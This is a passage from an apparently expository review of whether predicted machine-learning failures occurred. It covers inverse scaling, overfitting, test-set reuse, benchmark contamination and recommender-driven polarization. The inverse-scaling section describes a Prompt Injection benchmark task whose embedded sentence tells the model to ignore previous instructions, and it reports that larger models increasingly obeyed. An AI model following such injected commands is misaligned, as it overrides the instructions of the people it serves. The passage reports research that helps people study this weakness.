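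3. The final question separates the rules. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins. The expected value is 0.06 × $5 − 0.94 × $50 = −$46.70, so he made the wrong decision, but the outcome rule approves of it.
4. Small models guess and are right about half the time. Somewhat larger ones pick up the outcome rule, and their accuracy falls below chance.

In the contest, this decline began in models trained with around 10²² computing operations. It reversed in a larger model in 2022, but the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the task as an example of inverse scaling.

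### A larger model reverses some of the trends

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion weights and was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and accuracy on one rose throughout. On the other six, accuracy was U-shaped, falling at first and then rising again as the models grew.

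The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model size. The last column is for the largest model with one extra solved example in the prompt.

| Task | 1 billion | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, extra example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **U-shaped** | | | | | |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 84.1 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 74.2 |
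| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 52.7 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 57.8 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 50.5 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.4 |
| **Improved throughout** | | | | | |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 89.6 |
| **Still inverse** | | | | | |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 69.1 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 47.9 |
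| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 24.4 |

The eleventh task, Prompt Injection, uses prediction error instead of accuracy. The error rose from 0.3 in the smallest model to 2.2 in the third, then fell to 1.7 in the largest. Wei's team counted this as inverse scaling despite the final drop, so the split between four and six depends partly on judgment.

The largest model still did worse than the smallest on four of the six tasks with U-shaped curves, and it beat the smallest on only three of the eleven tasks overall. But the smallest model's score can be misleading. For example, the right answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that always says yes scores 100% without using any logic.

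With the extra example, three of the four remaining inverse tasks became U-shaped, and Redefine became flat. The choice of example affected the results, though. On Pattern Match Suppression, the largest model scored 24.4% when each question came with a different, randomly chosen example, but 0.2% when every question came with the same one. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the fixed example raised the score to 52.2%. It also raised the score on NeQA from 61.7% to 89.0%, but lowered the score on Sig Figs from 72.8% to 32.5%.

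### The distractor-task explanation

Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier "distractor task" whose answer is wrong for the real task. In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they score below chance. Large models can do the real task. The team called this explanation speculative and did not test it.

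Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, tested it on NeQA, a task that some of them had submitted to the contest. Its questions are negated, as in "A beagle is not a type of ___?", where the options are "dog" and "pigeon". The distractor task is to answer the question as if the "not" were missing.

A simplified formula shows why accuracy can fall and then rise. Let a be the model's accuracy on the ordinary questions and u the probability that it takes the negation into account. If the two are independent, its accuracy on the negated questions is

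ua + (1 − u)(1 − a)

In an invented example, a small model with a = 0.5 scores 50% whatever u is. A medium-sized model with a = 0.8 and u = 0.1 scores 26%, and a large one with a = 0.95 and u = 0.9 scores 86%. When u is below one half, better knowledge of beagles makes the model worse at the task.

When Zhang's team measured the two abilities separately in GPT-3 models, accuracy on ordinary questions rose steadily with model size, while the ability to tell negated questions from ordinary ones stayed low and then rose sharply. Better prompts made this sharp rise happen in smaller models. On the negated questions, accuracy fell with model size when the prompt was plain, fell and then rose when it included a hint, and rose steadily when it included examples of step-by-step reasoning. The team chose its 100 questions from those whose ordinary versions larger models answered better, so the pattern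 was probably clearer than it would be on a random set.

The distractor account is therefore well supported for negation. It gives less reason to expect a reversal on tasks where the problem is memorized text, because larger models also memorize that text better. In one Memo Trap example, the model must complete a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" with the word "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder". GPT-4's results fit this distinction. It scored 100% on Hindsight Neglect and nearly 100% on Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens, but it scored below chance on Memo Trap and did worse there than every GPT-3 model.

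### A trend that reversed for the worse

In the Prompt Injection task, a model must repeat or capitalize sentences without following any instructions they contain. One of the sentences is a command to ignore the previous instructions and list the Seven Dwarves. In the contest, the smallest models could not copy the sentences. Performance improved with training compute up to about 10²¹ operations, then got worse as models began to obey the inserted command.

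McKenzie and colleagues thought this weakness would probably keep growing with size, though they noted that developers could train models to distinguish instructions from other text. The result also shows that larger models can do worse at a task even when tests of smaller models alone would have led someone to predict further improvement.

### Newer models and ordinary tests

Models from 2025 did well on many of the contest's tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three models scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, and most were nearly perfect on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. On Memo Trap, o3 and o4-mini improved when they reasoned for longer, while Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it.

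The prediction that accuracy would keep falling was therefore false for Hindsight Neglect and Modus Tollens. The improvement may not be due to size alone, since developers had also changed how they trained models. The tests by Gema's team varied the length of reasoning, not model size, so they do not show whether larger size still reduces accuracy on Memo Trap. They also did not include Prompt Injection.

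Inverse scaling also appears in tests that nobody designed to produce it. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, compared 19 models from four families that process both images and text. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the smaller of two models in a family answered at least five more questions correctly on a subtask with at least 20 questions. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. When they compared only the smallest and largest models in the three families with more than two sizes, it happened in 9 of 666, or 1.4%.

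Some gaps were large. On a jigsaw task, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 84%, while one with 32 billion scored 62%. But in many of the 375 cases the gap was small enough to be chance, and models in the same family can differ in their training data and other parts as well as in size. When the models were asked to reason step by step, the smaller one was still at least five questions ahead in 96 cases.

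Long-winded answers may explain some failures in text models. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that small models beat large ones on 115 of 1,485 standard problems, while large ones did better on 715. When he asked seven models for short answers to those 115 problems, the small models' lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 15. Some of that change would be expected anyway, because he had selected problems on which the large models happened to do badly, and almost any change of prompt would probably have helped them. He did not try short answers on the problems where large models were ahead.

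### Does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

Reasoning models can be scaled in another way, by having the same model reason for longer. Gema's team warned that this could also lower accuracy, and designed tasks to show it. In one task, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability or pieces of computer code, and must say how many fruits you have.

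The team varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the first, it told the model how much to reason. In the second, it let the model decide, collected five answers to each question and sorted them by length. When the question included irrelevant mathematics, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer, under both methods. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when the model chose the length itself.

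The second method can make long reasoning look more harmful than it is. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes the hypothesis that models write long answers when they start on a wrong path and struggle to recover, in which case the error would cause the length. This could explain the result for DeepSeek R1, but not for Claude Opus 4, which also got worse when the researchers set the length.

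The effect appeared only in some tasks. Performance on standard arithmetic tests showed almost no change with longer reasoning. When models predicted students' grades, longer reasoning led several to rely less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were poorer predictors. Giving the models a few solved examples largely corrected this.

Later tests on factual questions mostly found that longer reasoning did little to improve accuracy. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, with almost no change in accuracy. Some models, including GPT-5 mini, invented more facts when they reasoned for longer. Gemini 2.5 improved with a larger reasoning budget because a small one often cut off its reasoning.

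Training can also remove the decline. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that accuracy fell sharply as a model that answers questions about sound reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the final answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 77% at 35 to 40 tokens, so long reasoning was still of little use on this task.

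## Did large networks, large batches and reused test sets lead to overfitting?

Long before anyone tested language models for inverse scaling, statisticians had reason to expect large models to overfit. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of the data used to build it, so that it does much better on those data than on new ones. Researchers warned that overfitting could result from training networks with more weights than examples, using large batches of examples at each training step, or choosing models by their scores on the same test set for years. All three practices are now routine, and enough time has passed to judge the warnings.

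### More weights than examples

Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat set out the case against large networks in 1992, in a paper on the "bias/variance dilemma". If one measures error by squared distance, a model's expected error on new data has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

When many models are each trained on a different sample of data, bias is the error of their average prediction, and variance is how much their predictions differ. Noise is randomness in the answers that no model can predict. A small network has high bias because it can't represent a complicated pattern. A large network can represent the pattern but also fits chance features of its sample, so its variance is high. Textbooks therefore taught that error on new data falls and then rises as models grow, and that a model with enough weights to reproduce every training example will do badly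 on new ones. Geman's team thought the feedforward networks of the time were largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception.

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that modern image classifiers are easily large enough to memorize their training data. They gave the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 random labels, so a frog might be labeled "truck". The labels now had no relation to the images, yet a network with about 1.6 million weights learned every one. It scored about 10% on the test images, which is chance for ten classes.

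With the correct labels, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, but it classified 89% of the test images correctly. When the researchers removed the usual precautions against overfitting, its test accuracy fell only to about 86%, so the precautions account for little of its success on new images.

The prediction that large networks would overfit rested on the false premise that variance keeps rising with the number of weights. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

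Ordinary linear regression shows why the peak occurs. Suppose there are 100 training examples, the inputs are independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, and each answer contains noise with a variance of 1. If several sets of weights fit the data perfectly, the method uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. With p weights, the expected error from the noise is p/(99 − p) when p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

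| Weights | 10 | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 0.11 | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With about 100 weights, very few settings fit the data, and reproducing the noise can require enormous weights. With 1,000 weights, countless settings fit, and the one with the smallest weights spreads the noise across so many of them that it hardly affects a new prediction.

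The formula leaves out bias, which grows with p in this example because choosing the smallest weights also dilutes the true pattern. Extra weights therefore help only if the solutions that training tends to find resemble the true pattern. They evidently do for photographs, although researchers understand why much less well for deep networks than for linear regression.

The warning that large networks would overfit was generally wrong. Overfitting still happens, especially with few examples, noisy labels or a model near the double descent peak, but the number of weights alone does not predict it. The warning applied to networks with more weights than training examples, which often isn't true of the largest language models. Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the number of weights in any version of the model.

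### Large batches and sharp minima

Each adjustment of the weights uses a batch of anywhere from one example to many thousands. Larger batches give a less noisy estimate of the best direction, and many chips can process them in parallel, which shortens training.

In 2016 Nitish Keskar and colleagues argued that training with large batches makes networks perform worse on new data. They said it leads to "sharp" minima, where a small change in the weights raises the error a lot. This matters because the best weights for new data are never exactly the best ones for the training data. If error rises by d² at a distance d from a flat minimum and by 100d² from a sharp one, a shift of 0.1 raises the error by 0.01 in the flat case and by 1 in the sharp one. They thought the noisier steps of small batches helped a model escape sharp minima.

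Laurent Dinh and colleagues soon showed that the same function can sit in a flat minimum or a sharp one, depending on which weights represent it. For example, a model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn gives the same answers with weights of 1 and 1 as with 10 and 0.1. But adding 0.1 to the second weight raises the answers by 10% in the first version and doubles them in the second. This result weakened Keskar's explanation, but the worse test scores still needed explaining.

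Two other teams found that large batches need not lower the scores. Elad Hoffer and colleagues (2017) raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. They also changed batch normalization, which uses averages over the batch to rescale the signals inside a network. Their version averaged over the same number of examples whatever the batch size. With these changes, batches of up to 4,096 did as well as small ones or better. Priya Goyal and colleagues (2017) raised the learning rate in direct proportion to the batch size. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet's more than one million photographs with batches of 64 to 8,192 and lost no accuracy, but their rule failed for larger batches.

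In *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2019) traced much of the disagreement to how each team had chosen its settings. Keskar's team, for example, had used the same learning rate for both of its batch sizes, which can itself create a difference in results.

1. For batches of 64 the best learning rate is 0.1, and for batches of 1,024 it is 0.8. With its best rate, each batch size gives a test error of 6%.
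2. Each doubling or halving away from the best rate makes things worse. The added error is 0.2 percentage points times the square of the number of doublings.
3. A researcher tunes the learning rate for batches of 64, finds 0.1, and uses it for both sizes. For batches of 1,024, 0.1 is three doublings too low, so the error is 6 + 0.2 × 9 = 7.8%. Large batches appear to cost 1.8 points.
4. If the researcher had tuned for batches of 1,024 instead, the small batches would have appeared worse by the same 1.8 points.
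5. Rules of thumb help but don't remove the bias. Hoffer's square-root rule gives a rate of 0.4 for the larger batches and Goyal's proportional rule gives 1.6. Each is one doubling off, which adds 0.2 points.

Shallue's team at Google therefore searched for the best settings separately at each batch size, usually with 100 trials each. They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of dataset, network and training algorithm, and found no evidence that larger batches make models worse on new data. The best learning rate tended to rise with batch size, but it sometimes fell, and it followed neither rule consistently.

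The training budget can also favor one batch size. Ten passes over 50,000 examples take 10,000 training steps with batches of 50, but 100 steps with batches of 5,000. Comparing models after the same number of passes therefore favors small batches, while comparing them after the same number of steps favors large ones, which have then processed more examples. Dominic Masters and Carlo Luschi had reported that a small image classifier got worse with batches larger than 16 when they fixed the number of passes. Shallue and colleagues confirmed that limit for the plain training algorithm, but found that it rose to 256 when they added a form of momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

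One advantage of small batches is that their noise apparently limits overfitting a little, but other techniques can do the same. With batches of more than 16,384, Shallue's team could not get ResNet-50 to its target error of 25% on ImageNet within the training budget until it added label smoothing, which trains a model to give slightly less confident answers. Label smoothing cut the error by up to one percentage point with large batches but made no visible difference with small ones.

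The team directly compared final accuracy on only two sets of small images and one language dataset. Even on the small images, up to 25 hours of training per setting may not have reached the best possible score. The team also chose the ranges of settings by hand and searched again when a batch size missed the target, which mostly helped large batches. Still, the drop in accuracy that Keskar's team reported probably came largely from tuning and training conditions, and what remained was minor and easy to correct.

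### How reusing a test set can inflate scores

Researchers estimate how a model will do on new data by testing it on a test set, which is data left out of training. The estimate is reliable if they use the test set once. But many teams test on the same public dataset, publish whatever scores well and borrow from one another's designs, so their models gradually absorb information about that test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warned in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) that this leads to what is now called adaptive overfitting.

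Reusing a test set can inflate scores more when researchers use earlier scores to choose later models. If they fix k models in advance and test them on n items, the largest error in any score is of order √(log k / n), or about one percentage point for 500 models and 50,000 items. If each choice can depend on earlier results, the worst-case error is of order √(k/n), or about ten percentage points for the same numbers of models and items.

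A cheater could get part of the way there without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the test consists of 50,000 yes-or-no questions.

1. The cheater submits 500 sheets of random answers. Each scores very close to 50%, typically within about 0.2 points.
2. The cheater reverses every sheet that scored below 50%. All 500 are now very slightly better than chance on this test.
3. For each question, the cheater takes the majority answer of the 500 sheets. The small advantages add up while the random errors partly cancel, and the combined sheet scores about 53%.
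4. On new questions, the same method of answering would score 50%.

The gain is three points rather than ten because √(k/n) gives only the order of magnitude. With 50,000 sheets instead of 500, the combined answers would score about 79% and still be useless on new questions.

Dwork and colleagues also claimed that there was already "clear evidence" of the harm in competitions run by the company Kaggle. Entrants in these competitions submit models repeatedly and see their scores on a public ranking. The organizers use a second test set only once, to decide the final result. Dwork's team wrote that comparing the two scores often revealed significant overfitting, and cited individual competitions.

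### Kaggle, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made the comparison systematically for more than 100 Kaggle competitions and were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting. Moritz Hardt co-wrote both this paper and the earlier warning, so he helped to show that the warning's best-known evidence did not generalize. A few competitions with large drops may have attracted attention because they were unusual.

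Kaggle entrants have a reason to be careful because they know a hidden test set will decide the prize, but academic researchers usually face no such check. Benjamin Recht and colleagues created one for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by collecting new test images with the original procedures and testing published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to the summary in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026).

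The pattern of these drops does not fit the predicted harm. If researchers had gradually adapted their models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Instead, the models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images as on the old ones. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, add that accuracy fell by a similar amount for models that predated ImageNet and so could not have adapted to it. The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder, despite the attempt to copy the original procedure.

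### Why the worst case did not happen

The bound of √(k/n) describes how much someone could overfit the test set by using every score as cleverly as possible. Researchers trying to build better classifiers use the scores much less efficiently, partly because their models resemble one another.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers. If two models have accuracies a and b and make their mistakes independently, the probability that both are right or both are wrong on a given image is

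ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If two models with the average accuracy of 75.6% made their errors independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 63% of test examples. Across all the pairs, the average would have been 62% under independence, but it was actually 85%. A researcher learns little more about the test set from a hundred nearly identical models than from one of them, and so has less opportunity to overfit to it.

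*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) offers another explanation. In a yes-or-no test, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but in a test with 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. The researchers proved that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to inflate accuracy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. They then tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose, using a good classifier to narrow down the likely answers. Their best attack gained about three percentage points from 5,000 queries, compared with the 32 points given by √(k/n).

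Arora and Zhang doubt how far the proof applies to real images, because it assumes an unnatural data distribution. Also, a good classifier often narrows the plausible classes for an image to two, which removes much of the protection.

Arora and Zhang propose a different way to limit how much reusing a test set could have inflated measured accuracy. A model can't contain much information about a test set if an expert could rebuild the model from a short description, using only knowledge from before the test set was created. They estimated that 426 bits would be enough to describe ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet classifier. Its measured error was 4.5%, counting an answer as correct if the right class was among its top five guesses. They calculated, with 95% confidence, that its true error was at most 7.4%. This assumes that an earlier model, AlexNet, did not depend on the test set. Without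 that assumption, the limit is 8.5%.

Fregonara and colleagues measured how much test scores are inflated by choosing a model's settings on the test set, which textbooks forbid. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, then picked the best one first by its score on a separate validation set and then by its score on the test set. Choosing by the test set raised the test scores of eight CIFAR-10 classifiers by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points. On MRPC, a smaller benchmark for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. Both methods picked the same settings in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs.

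The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers tuned all of them on the test set, but it could change if only some developers did so. On MRPC, the second-place model scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, while the leader scored 86.2% when tuned properly. The second-place model could therefore have ranked first if its developer alone had tuned on the test set.

The study tested random search, in which earlier scores don't influence later choices, and it covered one search at a time rather than years of work by many teams. It is therefore weaker evidence about accumulated reuse than the results on new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Together, the results indicate that adaptive overfitting is minor on popular benchmarks. The prediction that years of reuse would make their rankings useless was wrong because it was based on the worst case rather than the likely one.

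### Test questions in the training data

Test scores can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. This problem has become more important with language models because developers train them on so much text. Contamination reveals far more about a test than repeated testing does. A score on a test with 50,000 items conveys at most about 16 bits of information, while a leaked item can contain both the question and the answer.

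*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for copies of benchmark test items. At least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark's test set appeared word for word in one of the fine-tuning datasets. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

The researchers also looked for "semantic duplicates", texts that are worded differently from a test problem but pose the same problem or supply the idea needed to solve it. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. These are low estimates for the full corpus, because the team searched only 1% of the pre-training data. All the standard developer filters that the team tried, applied together, removed only 11%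 of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

To test whether copies of test questions in training data raise scores, Spiesberger's team ran an experiment with MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. They found no MuSR duplicates in the Olmo data they searched, so they could control the number of copies. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples. In one version, 500 of these were rewritten MuSR problems, four for each of 125 questions. The other 125 questions had no copies in the fine-tuning data. The table shows how many percentage points higher the contaminated models scored than models fine-tuned without the copies.

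| Model | Questions with copies | Questions without copies |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

Scores rose even on the questions without copies, so the models had learned something general about MuSR problems. In a separate experiment, Olmo's MuSR score rose by about 20 points after training on duplicates, but its score on a different set of detective stories stayed the same. A customer who took the higher MuSR score as a sign of better reasoning would have been misled. However, Olmo scored close to chance on this second set throughout, so that test might have missed a modest improvement.

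The size of the inflation in real models is uncertain. The team chose four copies per question because it estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem. But it copied 125 questions at once, so 5% of the fine-tuning data resembled a single benchmark. Part of Olmo's 11-point gain came from the uncontaminated model getting worse late in training.

The effect also varied between benchmarks. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and some versions lowered scores. Training on reworded MBPP exercises raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which suggests that the model had improved at programming in general. Contamination can therefore inflate scores by far more than the reuse of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet did, but a score can still be meaningful when the training data contain similar problems.

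## Did feeds trained for engagement polarize their users?

Social media companies use recommender systems to choose which posts or videos each person sees. They usually train these systems to maximize some form of engagement, such as clicks, replies or time spent watching. Critics warned that these feeds would surround people with views they already held and push them toward political extremes.

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the idea that personalized feeds isolate their users in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. He had noticed conservative friends disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's pursuit of watch time led viewers to more and more extreme videos, a path that became known as the "rabbit hole".

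An invented example shows how training on clicks could isolate a user.

1. A user clicks on 12% of the agreeable posts in her feed and 8% of the disagreeable ones. The feed starts with equal numbers of each.
2. Agreeable posts therefore get 60% of her clicks, and the system makes them 60% of her next feed.
3. Her habits stay the same, but agreeable posts now get 69% of her clicks, so their share rises again.
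4. After ten rounds, agreeable posts make up 98% of the feed.

Real feeds may never get that far, because they also depend on whom people follow and contain many nonpolitical posts.

The warning combined three claims: feeds narrow what people see, they change people's attitudes within months, and they have polarized whole societies over years. Any one of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

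### How narrow the feeds were

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's data on all its active adult users in the United States. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. Only 20.6% of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. Explicitly political posts made up about 7% of the median user's feed.

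These figures do not show how much of the imbalance came from the ranking, because people tend to befriend and follow others like themselves. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) isolated the ranking's effect by comparing the usual feed with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. On Facebook, people with the chronological feed saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, so the usual ranking did narrow what people saw.

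The pattern was different on X, formerly Twitter, in 2023, when the algorithm showed Democrats slightly more conservative content than the chronological feed did. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds and 5.4% in their chronological feeds. For Republicans and independents, counted as one group, the shares were 54.2% in the algorithmic feeds and 52.4% in the chronological feeds. The algorithm also showed both groups more posts by activists on their own side.

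For most users, exposure narrowed only slightly. Few people lived in anything like the predicted sealed bubble, and the ranking caused only part of the imbalance. But a fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users is still about 48 million people, and the averages reveal little about what happened to them.

### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

In a study of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, Guess's team randomly assigned some to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US presidential election. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The team found no significant effect on political knowledge, disagreement over issues, or affective polarization (hostility toward the opposing party).

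In a parallel experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan's team kept the algorithm but moved posts from like-minded sources down the feed. The table shows what each group saw between 24 September and 23 December 2020.

| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources with the opposite leaning | 20.7% | 27.9% |
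| From other sources | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From repeat spreaders of misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

The team measured eight kinds of political attitude, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. None changed significantly. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the team could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 or more on any of them. On a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.03 is less than one point.

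These results are strong evidence against the claim that like-minded content quickly makes people more extreme. But for ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced such content rather than adding to it, and they note that the two changes might not have equal and opposite effects. Participants had also used Facebook before the study, some for many years. If the feed had already changed their views, three months of different posts might not change them back.

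### Emergency changes during the experiments

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, changed its ranking while the experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In a separate dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

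Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. For a rough estimate of how much the emergency measures could have contributed, suppose they cut the algorithmic share by 24% throughout the study and did not affect the chronological feed. If the chronological share is set at 100, the algorithmic share was 59.1 with the measures and would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, without them. The difference would then have been 22% instead of 41%. This probably overstates the correction, since the study began almost six weeks before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi's team could not be sure that the ranking changes caused the whole drop.

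Guess's team acknowledged in its paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the system changed during the experiment. The objection also applies to Nyhan's experiment, which ran on the same dates. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* adds that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

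The random assignment is still valid, because both groups lived through the same election on the same platform. But the experiments cannot establish the effect of Facebook's ordinary ranking, without the emergency measures. It is also unclear which way those measures biased the results on attitudes. Without them, the two feeds would probably have been more alike in untrustworthy content, but they might have differed more in other ways.

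### Radicalization on YouTube

Researchers have tested the rabbit hole theory more directly. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) summarizes later work as showing that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that many were looking for those channels.

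Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) examined the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. Viewers of far-right channels were a small and stable share of YouTube's news audience, and the team found no evidence that recommendations systematically led people to those channels. YouTube announced in January 2019 that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, but this precaution cannot explain the result because most of the records predate it.

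Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined surveys with browsing data from 1,181 people in 2020. Most viewing of extremist and similar channels came from a small group of people, most of whom already scored high on racial and gender resentment. People who did not subscribe to these channels rarely saw recommendations for them and rarely followed those they saw.

Browsing records reflect both the algorithm's recommendations and the viewer's choices, so other teams used automated accounts. Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 of them to imitate users with different political leanings. YouTube recommended videos that matched each account's leaning, increasingly so for right-leaning accounts that kept following its suggestions, but the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme. Channels that the researchers considered problematic, such as those promoting conspiracy theories,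 supplied at most 2.5% of recommendations, though 36.1% of the accounts encountered at least one.

In 2024 Hosseinmardi's team reported on accounts that copied a real person's viewing history and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, these accounts went on to watch less partisan material than the real people did. The difference was largest for people who watched a lot of partisan content, the opposite of what the rabbit-hole theory predicts.

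Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) built a video site that resembled YouTube and used real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, they gave people either balanced or politically slanted recommendations. Even strongly slanted recommendations had only limited effects on opinions about policy. But the exposure was short and could not reproduce years of daily viewing.

The claim that YouTube's recommendations routinely radicalized ordinary viewers was therefore wrong, at least in the United States between 2016 and 2019. The audits with automated accounts are weaker evidence for this because they were done after YouTube had taken precautions. None of these studies rules out that recommendations radicalized a few people, and an effect on one viewer in 100,000 would be hard to detect even in Hosseinmardi's data.

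### Hostile posts on X

The evidence from X is less reassuring. In February 2023, Milli's team recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The participants rated both sets without knowing which was which.

The tweets chosen by the engagement-trained algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological set, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and expressed more anger, by 0.47. Participants said the algorithm's political tweets made them feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and they did not prefer these tweets to the political tweets in the chronological set. The ratings measure immediate reactions to tweets, not lasting changes in attitude.

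In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested whether hostile posts change how people feel about the other party. They wrote a browser extension that reordered X feeds as people used them. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension treated posts with at least four of these features as hostile. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw.

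The study lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with altered feeds in the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. They rated their warmth toward the other party from 0 to 100.

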